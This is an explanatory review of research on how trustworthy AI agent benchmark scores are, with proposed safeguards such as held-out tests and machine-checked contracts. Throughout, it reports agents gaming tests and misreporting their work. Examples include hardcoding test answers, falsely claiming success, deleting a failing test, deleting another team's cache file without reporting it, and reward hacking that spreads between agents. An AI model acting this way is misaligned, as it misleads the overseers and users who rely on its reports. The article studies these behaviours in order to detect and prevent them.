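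3. Use one half to weight the prompts, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score the weighted mix on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

SIREN also estimates a margin of error that accounts for the selection as well as the final scoring.

The team tested eleven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and law, with two tuning programs and four budgets, for a total of 176 comparisons. Each comparison tested whether the tuned prompts beat the model's default prompt. Reporting the best score gave the right answer in 109 cases, and SIREN in 167. For Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6% in mathematics. The best tuned prompt appeared to score 21.4%, which would favor deploying it, but SIREN's estimate for the tuned result was 19.3%, which would favor keeping the default.

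These counts favor SIREN because its own weighting rule defines the "right answer". With the settings in the experiments, a prompt with 30% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 20%, so the rule nearly averages the whole shortlist. Someone who deploys only the top prompt should usually expect to do better than that average. Best-score reporting exceeded SIREN's reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and tuning program, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference comes from comparing two deployment rules.

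Another of their baselines helps to isolate the luck by picking a single winner on one half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits. Reporting the best score gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this baseline for every combination of subject and tuning program. This gap slightly overstates the luck, because choosing on half the questions leads to somewhat worse choices. An inflation of under a point is small, but many of the differences between tuned and default prompts were no larger.

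### Selection no better than chance

Many agents improve themselves in a loop. A model proposes a change to the agent's instructions or memory, the agent tries some tasks, and the change stays if the score goes up. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) argues that such loops stall because they can't identify which changes are improvements, not because the proposals are bad.

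One experiment tested 100 generated "skills", short written instructions for an agent, by running an agent with each one 8 to 15 times on each of 11 command-line tasks. When a selector compared two skills using one run of each, the skill with the better run was also better across the remaining runs 49.7% of the time, where a coin flip would give 50%. Letting the selector see two runs didn't help, and neither did asking an AI judge to read the full record of a run.

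In a second pool of 100 skills, each with 160 pass-or-fail runs, the top skill succeeded 57.5% of the time against an average of 49.2%. That lead of 8.3 points is weak evidence of a real difference, because the best of 100 identical skills could lead by up to about 10 points by luck. The researchers therefore compared their pool with simulated pools of equally good skills. Choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8% in the real pool and 58.4% in the simulated ones. The 3.4-point difference suggests that some skills were better than others, but only modestly.

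Repeating such a selection over many rounds produces recorded gains that can disappear on retesting. In 16 runs of two popular methods, the final recorded gains were 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers tested the same instructions eight more times on the same tasks, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

Averaging over 16 test runs per candidate instead of one raised the mean final score of one method from 61.4% to 64.4%. With single runs, a mediocre candidate sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck, and later candidates could not beat that score, so the loop stalled within four rounds.

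The noise also undermines comparisons between methods. To detect a true difference of Δ points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / Δ²

independent runs, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run's score. On the command-line tasks *s* was about 4.1 points. In nine papers that the researchers surveyed, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points, which works out to 23 runs per method. The other three benchmarks needed between 5 and 19. Of the 171 published results behind that median, only 6 averaged over more than one run of the method.

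Some published gains were far too large to be noise, but most of those came from flaws in the grading. In one spreadsheet benchmark, the grader treated every formula as an empty cell, so an agent could gain about 30 points by writing plain values. Across the benchmarks with a reported gain above 3 points, adding one well-chosen sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Repairing the graders cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8. In a noisy loop, a shortcut that works on most tasks at once is easy to detect because it raises the score much more than a small real improvement, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

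The finding that selection did no better than chance comes from one benchmark, where the candidates were pieces of text that guide an agent. Zeng, Lan and colleagues point out that programs with a repeatable score are easier to compare, and that searches for faster code have shown steady progress.

### When the real benchmark fell as the proxy rose

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents write programs that find short recurring patterns in DNA. While working, the agents saw their scores on 15 synthetic datasets, which served as a *proxy*, or substitute, for the real goal. Smith later scored saved versions of the programs on 53 real datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one run, the real score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the proxy score, which could exceed 1, climbed to 1.0193. The agent's final report would have presented this last version as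 its best, although it had the lowest real score of the three.

Smith found the same failure without repeated feedback. In a pool of 114 programs that agents wrote in a single attempt, choosing the highest proxy score from larger samples led to worse real performance. That result depends on one program, which had the top proxy score but did very badly on real data. In a second pool with no such program, larger samples led to better choices. So the harm from selection can depend on whether the pool contains a single overrated candidate, which is more likely the longer an agent searches.

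The single attempts also provide a fair baseline for the agents that worked in a loop. An average single attempt scored 0.764 on the proxy, but the best of 15 would score 0.846 on average. An agent that reaches 0.846 after 15 rounds has therefore gained nothing from its feedback, even though it seems to have improved. Seven of the ten loop designs failed to beat this baseline when Smith drew the single attempts from the second pool. The most elaborate design did worse than the baseline and used seven to eight times as many tokens. A formula that assumes normally distributed scores would have put the best of 15 at 0.89, so resampling actual scores is safer. The study covers one model and one task.

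### An agent that memorized its test

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct kind of exploitation. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts to write a program that reads an automatic transcript of a Quran recitation and identifies the verses recited. Each attempt could last up to an hour or 30 experiments, and the agents scored their programs on 258 transcripts. The score measured errors, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

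Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. But each Codex program contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while the Claude Code programs contained none. One Codex program had a rule that matched a single garbled transcript and returned its answer. The agents were scored on the same transcripts they worked with, and whenever a program made a mistake, the test report printed the correct verses. The instructions did not prohibit memorizing them.

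For a second study, the team kept 107 of the transcripts for a final test, removed the correct answers from the reports, told the agents about the final test, and ran each attempt in a separate copy of the project. They added the separate copies after a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through the shared project history. Codex stopped hardcoding verses altogether, but the team made all four changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

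Codex's programs still scored much better on the practice transcripts than on the final test. One went from 0.008 to 0.079, where lower is better. Yet Codex's general method did better than Claude Code's on finding the verses and dividing up the text, averaging 0.085 on the final test against 0.121. An agent that games its test may also have done good work, and distinguishing the two requires data the agent hasn't seen.

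The team put the best program into production. Its error score was 0.079, about a tenth of the old hand-built program's 0.760. However, 0.5 of the old program's score came from a single recording that it mistook for recitation. Without that 0.5, the old program's score would be about three times the new one's. The team also used the final test to choose the winner, so 0.079 is probably a little too low, and for that reason Askarbekuly and colleagues don't treat it as an independent evaluation.

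### The same runs with a different score

People can also select among ways of calculating a score. If an agent makes 20 attempts, of which 10 crash and 8 succeed, its success rate is 40% if crashes count and 80% if they don't. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, recalculated published results from saved outputs and changed only the reporting rule:

| Benchmark | Change in the rule | Effect |
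|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Count only gold medals, instead of any result above the median | Success rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | Grade the agent's actions, instead of the final state of the database | Scores move by up to 16.9 points, and two models swap places |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Leave out tasks with no submitted fix, instead of counting them as failures | One system's lead shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
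| HumanEval (short programs) | Use a different testing program | Scores move by 0.6 points |

The largest change, 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, comes partly from how success is defined, since winning a gold medal is harder than beating the median. The software-repair case is more worrying because few readers would think to ask about the missing fixes. One system submitted nothing on 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other submitted nothing on 4.

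Readers usually can't check how much of a best score is noise or selection. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. They propose publishing a "rollout card", which contains the records of the runs, the rule used to calculate each score, and a list of what that rule leaves out. Anyone can then apply a different rule to the same records without paying for new runs. This lets others see the effect of choosing a flattering rule, though it doesn't prevent anyone from choosing one.

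### What an honest best score costs

The most important protection is to keep the data for the final score separate from the data for the search. The agent can then try any number of versions, and the winner's score on the new data won't be inflated by selection. This leaves less data for the search: the recitation team set aside 107 of its 258 transcripts. A small final test is also imprecise. At 80% accuracy, 100 emails give a standard error of 4 points, and halving that error takes 400 emails. Once someone uses the final test to choose between versions, it becomes part of the search, and selection can inflate its scores too.

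Computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of that number. The 23 runs per method on the command-line tasks would take about a billion tokens, at 43 million per run, before any final testing. Finding the source of the noise first can reduce the number of runs needed. On those tasks, most of the noise came from testing, so about 3 runs per method would be enough if each result were tested many times. For a program that gives the same output every time, the money is better spent on new test cases than on reruns.

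Counting every attempt, including crashes and abandoned versions, takes little more than storage and lets a reader compare the winning score with the best score expected from that many tries. The system that runs the tests has to keep the count, because an agent may leave out its failures. A locked list of expected runs can reveal any that are missing. Even a complete count allows only a rough correction, because a thousand near-copies of one program offer far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand independent programs.

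Setting the reporting rule in advance takes no computing time, but it means the team can't later change a bad rule without disclosing it. The team has to decide before the first run how to treat crashes and missing answers (as INFERENCEBENCH did when it scored a failed server as 1×), and some of those decisions will turn out to be poor. The recitation team's rule let a single recording outweigh every other difference between the agents, so they also reported the parts of the score separately. Smith made twelve changes to the plan for the DNA study and dated each one without editing the original text, so readers can see which decisions came after the results.

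## Was a passing score earned, and would users accept the work?

Even a score that holds up on every rerun means little if the test is wrong, if the agent cheated, or if nobody wants the result. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an agent delivers a fix that passes every test. The tests may not include a double payment, so almost any change would have passed. The agent may have satisfied the tests without repairing the payment code. Or the repair may work, but the shop's engineers refuse it because it copies the same code into six places that they would have to maintain. A better test would catch the first problem, and a record of how the agent worked might reveal the second, but only the engineers can decide whether the repair is acceptable to them.

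### A grader that compared the answer with itself

Software testers call the rule that decides between pass and fail an *oracle*. Every result depends on it, but few people test the oracle itself. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, did so for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, where an agent changes records in a company's database. The oracle checks that the agent's replies contain certain text, and it checks the database in three steps:

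1. It takes a hash of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution.
3. It takes a hash of the result and compares the two.

This gives the right verdict the first time, but the oracle never restores the agent's version of the database. Chen's test program scored each session separately after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution. The oracle therefore compared the reference solution with itself, and nearly every session passed. The benchmark's own software uses only the first verdict, so its scores don't have this error.

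Chen corrected the results by replaying the recorded actions from 4,320 sessions on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 sessions changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass.

| Agent | Faulty score | Corrected score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
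| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

The agents lost different numbers of points in the correction, which changed their ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Its original lead was too small to be meaningful, and so is the corrected lead of Qwen3.7-Plus over Qwen3.8-Max, but both Qwen models are now clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these 30 tasks.

Chen proposes eight checks for oracles. For example, an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and scoring a session must leave the database unchanged. To test the checks, Chen planted faults in three oracles. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that measurably changed an oracle's behavior. In each oracle, they missed the fault that hides the oracle's own crashes. Chen chose the faults, so the checks may catch a different share of unknown ones. The method also did not transfer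 to a second benchmark.

### When the task and its test disagree

Often the oracle works as its author intended but doesn't match the instructions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of software agents, are broken. The audit describes four kinds of fault:

- Strict tests demand details that the instructions never mention, and reject working solutions.
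- Vague instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Lax tests check too little, so unfinished work passes.
- Misleading instructions point the agent toward the wrong behavior.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed this way, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

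Leading models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them by guessing unstated requirements, remembering the published fixes, or benefiting from lax tests. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

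Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, blame the way people build benchmarks. A task has four parts: the instructions, the software environment, a reference solution and the verifier. If people write these separately, the parts easily end up describing slightly different tasks. *Anchor* calls this *artifact drift*, where "artifact" means a part of the test task, not the agent's output. *Anchor* cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

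Their remedy is to write the task only once. A domain expert and an engineer express it as an optimization problem, with the decisions to make, the rules to obey and the quantity to minimize. A solver either rejects a version of the problem or finds a solution and proves it optimal. A program then generates all four parts of the task from the solved problem.

Suppose two customers each order 10 units of a product, the warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The solver proves the lowest possible cost, but many plans achieve it because the company can use either supplier and give the stock to either customer. The verifier accepts any plan that follows the rules and reaches that cost, so it doesn't reject a good plan for differing from the reference solution.

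Rana and Ivanov used about 40 hours of interviews and reviews with experts to build 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks. On every task, an agent that does nothing scores zero and the reference solution gets full marks. In 16,159 runs, no agent beat the proven optimum while obeying every rule. Such a result would have meant that the verifier had a hole or the optimization problem had an error.

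None of these checks can find a rule that the expert forgot. If the company refuses to buy from a certain supplier and nobody wrote that down, the instructions, reference solution and verifier will be consistent with one another and all be wrong. The method also works only if the final state of a database shows whether the work succeeded, which rules out tasks such as negotiating with a supplier.

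### Four checks on a recorded pass

Even a sound test may not show how the agent arrived at its answer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* combines the rerun of the benchmark's grader with three other checks:

1. **Regrading.** The rerun must confirm the recorded result.
2. **Source of the answer.** A program traces each correct value to a computation in the run or to something the agent was given. If the task required a computation and the run contains none, the pass was not earned.
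3. **Honest report.** The agent's final message must not claim success when the regraded result shows a failure.
4. **Repetition.** The agent does the task five times, and every result must fall in the same band: pass, partial or fail.

An AI model helps to label unclear evidence, by a majority of three votes, but fixed rules decide each verdict.

The researchers, who work at the company Centific, applied these checks to five agents on 108 long professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Every agent repeated 50 of the tasks. The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on those 50 tasks, but only 19 of the passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks.

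| Agent | Recorded passes | Failed regrading | Failed source check | False report | Unstable | Cleared all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 84 | 34 | 31 | 7 | 20 | 19 |

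A result that earns a passing score can still fail several other checks. In a medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks, and regrading confirmed the score. But the agent had copied a value from the instructions that it was supposed to compute. When it repeated the task five times, it scored 1 in three runs and 0 in the other two.

Some of the other 65 passes may be genuine, because a pass also fails a check when evidence is missing. The grader could neither confirm nor contradict the result in 11 of the 34 regrading failures, and 9 of the 31 failures in the source check also had no verdict. Leaving out tasks that nobody could regrade raises the share of passes that cleared all four checks to 25.7%. Of the 84 passes, 34 cleared both regrading and repetition, which don't rely on an AI model's verdict on the agent.

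The source check can show that a computation is missing, but not that the agent meant to deceive. The researchers reviewed by hand all 63 cases it flagged for two of the agents and upheld every one. But when they planted correct answers in runs that had passed the check, it caught 36 of the 38 that had no source in the run and only 2 of the 45 that the run's own code had written.

The share of the 50 tasks that changed band over the five repeats ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are unstable, since only 25% of Sonnet's tasks changed band in a separate set of repeats on 87 tasks that included the same 50. One of the 19 passes that cleared every check scored zero on all five repeats, but the rule counted it as stable because the repeats agreed with each other.

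On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks. Instability was the main problem, with 68 passes changing band. The source check flagged less, partly because it traces answer values and most of these tasks ask for working code. It would not detect code written only to satisfy the tests.

### Agents that overstate their success

The third check rejected few of the recorded passes, but agents often falsely reported success on tasks they had failed. On the 97 tasks that could be regraded, the five agents each made between 17 and 55 confirmed false claims of success. Three newer agents made fewer on the same tasks: 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13 for Grok 4.7. Even when a false claim is an honest mistake, it misleads a company that relies on the agent's message.

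The same problem arises in research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a method for training AI models that would match a recent human-designed method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether agents can invent one.

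Serious misreporting seems rarer in everyday programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. The 2% counts only severe cases and is a share of all sessions, including those where the agent succeeded, so it isn't comparable with the counts above.

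### Which models cheat most

Gray Swan, a security startup, began publishing cheating rates for individual models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. A test that measured only free space would have passed that run.

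The table combines rates from the tracker with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It covers 8 of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
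| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Cheating in an extra 7.5% of the runs in just one scenario would account for the gap between the two GPT models. The large differences are more credible, and the Centific results agree on the two models that both teams tested. Centific's source check found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 6.2% of tasks and Grok 4.7 on 43.3%.

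Rates also depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the source check on 12 of its 18 passes in Agents' Last Exam, but on none of its 19 in Terminal-Bench. A company therefore can't take 0.8% as the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on the company's own tasks.

These figures exclude any cheating that went undetected. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, searched its test records with an AI monitor and treats the rates it found as lower bounds. All five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, and when they were asked about it afterwards, fewer than half of their answers described the cheating as wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case that its tool found, but also warns that the tool may have missed some.

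Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's submission. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. A team that catches a cheat should therefore probably remove it from the shared record, not just mark it as rejected.

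### Passing code that maintainers would not merge

An AI agent can pass a fair test without cheating and still produce unusable code. In a study published in March 2026, researchers paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used open-source Python tools, to review 296 code changes by AI agents. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to *merge*, or add to the project. The changes addressed 95 real problems from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests while 31 had failed.

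The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect strictness or inconsistency rather than bad code. To adjust for this, the researchers divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the agents scored 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

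False acceptances were a much bigger issue on this benchmark than false rejections. Among the 31 changes that failed the tests, which covered 27 problems, the maintainers found a valid repair for only one problem.

The result is easy to overstate. The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap describes agents that are more than a year old. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their changes after a maintainer objects. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The researchers warn that the gap doesn't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and they think better instructions could fix many of the problems.

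The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this trend is weak. Among models that were the best available at their release, the estimate falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Merged speedups that were not faster

Maintainers can also accept work that doesn't do what it claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make open-source software more efficient. By October 2025, maintainers had decided on 1,105 of them and merged 57%. They gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

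The researchers reran some of the changes from each group. They chose 30 rejected changes that came with a measured improvement, and got 23 of them to run. A claim counted as reproduced if

*m* − 1 ≥ ½(*c* − 1),

where *c* is the claimed speedup and *m* the measured one. A program that was supposed to run three times as fast had to run at least twice as fast. Only 6 of the 23 claims met this fairly lenient standard, 4 were partly reproduced, and 13 showed no improvement or got worse. The median speedup was 1.02×. With just three runs per version, and test workloads that an AI agent had built in 16 of the 23 cases, these are rough measurements.

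The researchers measured 30 merged changes more carefully, running each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. Of these changes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 were faster but fell short of the claim, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that its own tests didn't cover. The researchers picked changes they could run in isolation, so 18 out of 30 is not an estimate of the success rate for merged changes in general. The two groups also went through different tests, so readers can't judge from these figures whether maintainers chose well.

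Other evidence suggests that many decisions had little to do with measured speed. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% as an agent's record of earlier merges in the same project grew, but it didn't rise when the change came with tests. People also merged 306 changes by agents they operated themselves, 209 of them within an hour, and nearly all of those 209 without a written review. One owner took four minutes to merge a change that was supposed to store audio data for reuse. The code never filled in the field it used to recognize stored data, so the program kept recalculating everything.

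More recent data suggest that this lack of evidence isn't limited to agents. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes by agents with 1,130 by people, up to June 2026. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's. About four fifths of the changes in each group came with an argument or test to support them, but only about half of those included a performance figure. Agents relied on benchmarks less often than people, though that difference had disappeared by the end of the period.

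Reviewers asked for a measurement to show whether a change was faster in only 13 of the 480 rejections that Qi and colleagues studied. In one, a reviewer asked GitHub's Copilot agent what its change would save in practice. The agent replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the change was closed within four hours.

### Research that the original authors rejected

Open-ended research may have no test to pass, so acceptance depends on expert judgment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes agents that worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but the judges were unusually well qualified because they had worked on the same questions themselves.

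## What can a machine-checked contract guarantee?

The experts who rejected those two research results judged them only after the agents had finished. Another approach is to decide in advance what an agent must deliver, in terms a program can check. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to test whether a new program for spotting pneumonia on X-rays is more accurate than the old one. Before the agent starts, a doctor approves a list of conditions. The agent must use a certain set of X-rays, train each program 12 times from different random starting points, and save the result of every run. When the agent finishes, a checking program compares the saved files with the list and ignores the agent's own summary.

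A list like this is a mechanical trust contract. If the checking program has accurate records, it can guarantee that the agent met the conditions, but not that the doctor chose the right ones.

### One idea, many names

The phrase has no standard definition, and researchers have given different names to arrangements that overlap:

| Name | What people fix in advance | What a program checks |
|---|---|---|
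| Study contract | The question, data, runs and permitted claims of a study | Whether the study that ran is the one that people approved |
| Delegation contract | The task, the files an agent may change, and the report it must return | Changed files, forbidden actions and tests |
| Execution and scoring contracts | How to run a model and calculate its score | Whether the run used those settings and scoring programs |
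| Release gate | The accuracy a result needs and the checks it must pass | Whether anyone may use the result |
| Evidence file | A requirement in the project's documents | Whether the agent listed current inputs for its reasoning |
| Proof-carrying contract | Limits on the agent's actions, and a goal | A proof that each action stays within the limits |

Other proposals control what an agent may do as well as what it delivers. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends "executable contracts", under which the agent picks an operation and ordinary code validates the request and carries it out. The "Execution Release Contract" in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) ties permission to one exact proposed action. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) drafts a "Verifiable Task Contract" that makes one party financially liable if the agent doesn't deliver.

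Some contracts between agents depend on an AI model's judgment instead of a mechanical check. Anthropic, for example, built a system that writes applications using three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The generator and the evaluator reportedly agree on what "done" means before each stage, but the evaluator, an AI model, decides whether the work meets that definition.

### Who controls the contract

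Software companies have long separated writing a program from releasing it. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) applies this separation to agents. It covers who may declare the work done, what evidence they need, and what record is kept afterwards.

An agent will often draft the contract, because writing precise conditions is tedious, but a person has to approve it. After that, the agent must not be able to change the conditions, the approval, the records of what happened, or any reference answers the checking program uses. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies this rule to an agent that proposes improvements to itself. The agent can't edit its own acceptance criteria, and its stated confidence doesn't affect whether a proposal passes the gate.

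A contract can also prevent agents from changing the scoring method during a run. *SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) evaluates speech software under two contracts. The execution contract fixes the model version, software, hardware, numerical precision and settings. The scoring contract fixes the test data, the steps that clean up the model's output, and the formula. Agents choose among registered options before a run, but they can't write a new scoring rule during it, and any change requires a new contract and a new run identity. Three published text-to-speech systems tested this way had error rates that differed from the published ones by 0.02 to 0.52 percentage points, some higher and some lower. The original papers may have used different settings as well as different scoring, so the differences don't show that anyone made a mistake.

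The checking program must also get its facts from a source other than the agent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that one model submitted work in every trial but, according to an outside test, solved only 44% of the tasks. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a gate that queries the experiment log directly to confirm that the run exists and finished, that all the required files are there, and that any agreed thresholds were met.

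Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much the source of the facts matters. An agent repeatedly revised work whose value depended on how simulated users responded, but it had no access to the simulation. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A strong AI judge that read the full text, the changes and its own earlier verdicts did little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where success was visible in the artifact, the same judge accepted no bad changes. This was a small pilot with one agent, but it suggests that using a better judge can't replace measuring the result.

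A gate can also stop measuring without producing an error. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform where an AI judge scored the diversity of training data before the platform used it. In the deployed setting, the judge gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the data were. It gave the same score when the researchers removed every mention of imbalance from its instructions. The researchers suggest deleting the property that a gate is meant to measure and checking whether the score changes. A contract also needs a rule for missing checks. Under the "review contract" in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a review that never arrived can't count as one that found no problems.

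### The eight parts of a study contract

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, worked out the most detailed version for research agents. Their study contract has eight components, here filled in for the X-ray study:

| Component | In the X-ray study |
|---|---|
| *Q*, the question and the scope of the claim | Is the new program more accurate on this hospital's X-rays? |
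| *D*, the identity of the data | One exact set of X-rays, with each patient's images kept together |
| *A*, the arms, or things to compare | The new program and the old one |
| *M*, the measures and decision rules | Accuracy; the new program must lead by 2 points |
| *R*, the expected runs | 12 runs for each program, 24 in total |
| *O*, the evidence required | A results file for every run |
| *H*, the authority and approval | The doctor's verified approval |
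| *Π*, the adaptation policy | The agent may end a run early if accuracy stops rising |

From these components, Waks and Glocker derive four properties that someone can check:

1. **The study that ran is the approved one.** Hashes link the approved plan to the software that translates it into runs, to the instructions for each run, and to the recorded observations. A change to the plan after approval cancels the approval.
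2. **Every expected run has an entry.** The agent can't drop a failed run from the count or add a retry as if it were a new run.
3. **The claim stays within its scope.** If the agent tested only one hospital's X-rays, it can claim an improvement there but not at other hospitals.
4. **A person gave the approvals.** The agent can draft an approval but can't issue one, and a "yes" typed into a chat doesn't count.

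The first property depends on knowing which changes matter. Batch size, the number of examples a program processes at once during training, can affect what the program learns even though it looks like an engineering detail, so the contract has to state whether the agent may change it. Matching hashes also can't show that the software translated the plan faithfully.

Some evidence needs a person to judge it, and the contract marks which evidence does. The prototype is also incomplete. In an audit of 14 unauthorized steps, the prototype refused 11. The audit never reached the other three, so Waks and Glocker don't count the audit as passed.

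### When 4 of 24 runs disappear

Waks and Glocker illustrate the second property with a study of 24 planned runs, of which 20 succeed. The record must account for all 24, because a reviewer who sees only the 20 results may find nothing wrong with them.

The missing four can reverse the conclusion. Suppose all 12 runs of the old X-ray program finish, with an average accuracy of 82%. The new program finishes 8 runs, with an average of 85%, and the other 4 fail to learn anything. On the 20 successful runs, the new program leads by 3 points. If the contract counts a failed run as 50%, the accuracy of guessing, the new program's average becomes

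(8 × 85 + 4 × 50) / 12 ≈ 73.3%,

and it trails by almost 9 points.

The 50% rule is only one option, and it would be unfair to the new program if the four runs failed because of a power cut. Waks and Glocker require only that the contract state beforehand how to treat missing runs, so an average need not include all 24. If the contract allows it, the agent may retry the four failed runs, and the record would then show 28 attempts at 24 runs.

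*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) uses the same principle in a system that computes its totals from the run records rather than from the agents' reports. The paper acknowledges that its trials don't show how much of the result is due to this design and how much to the model.

### Room to explore

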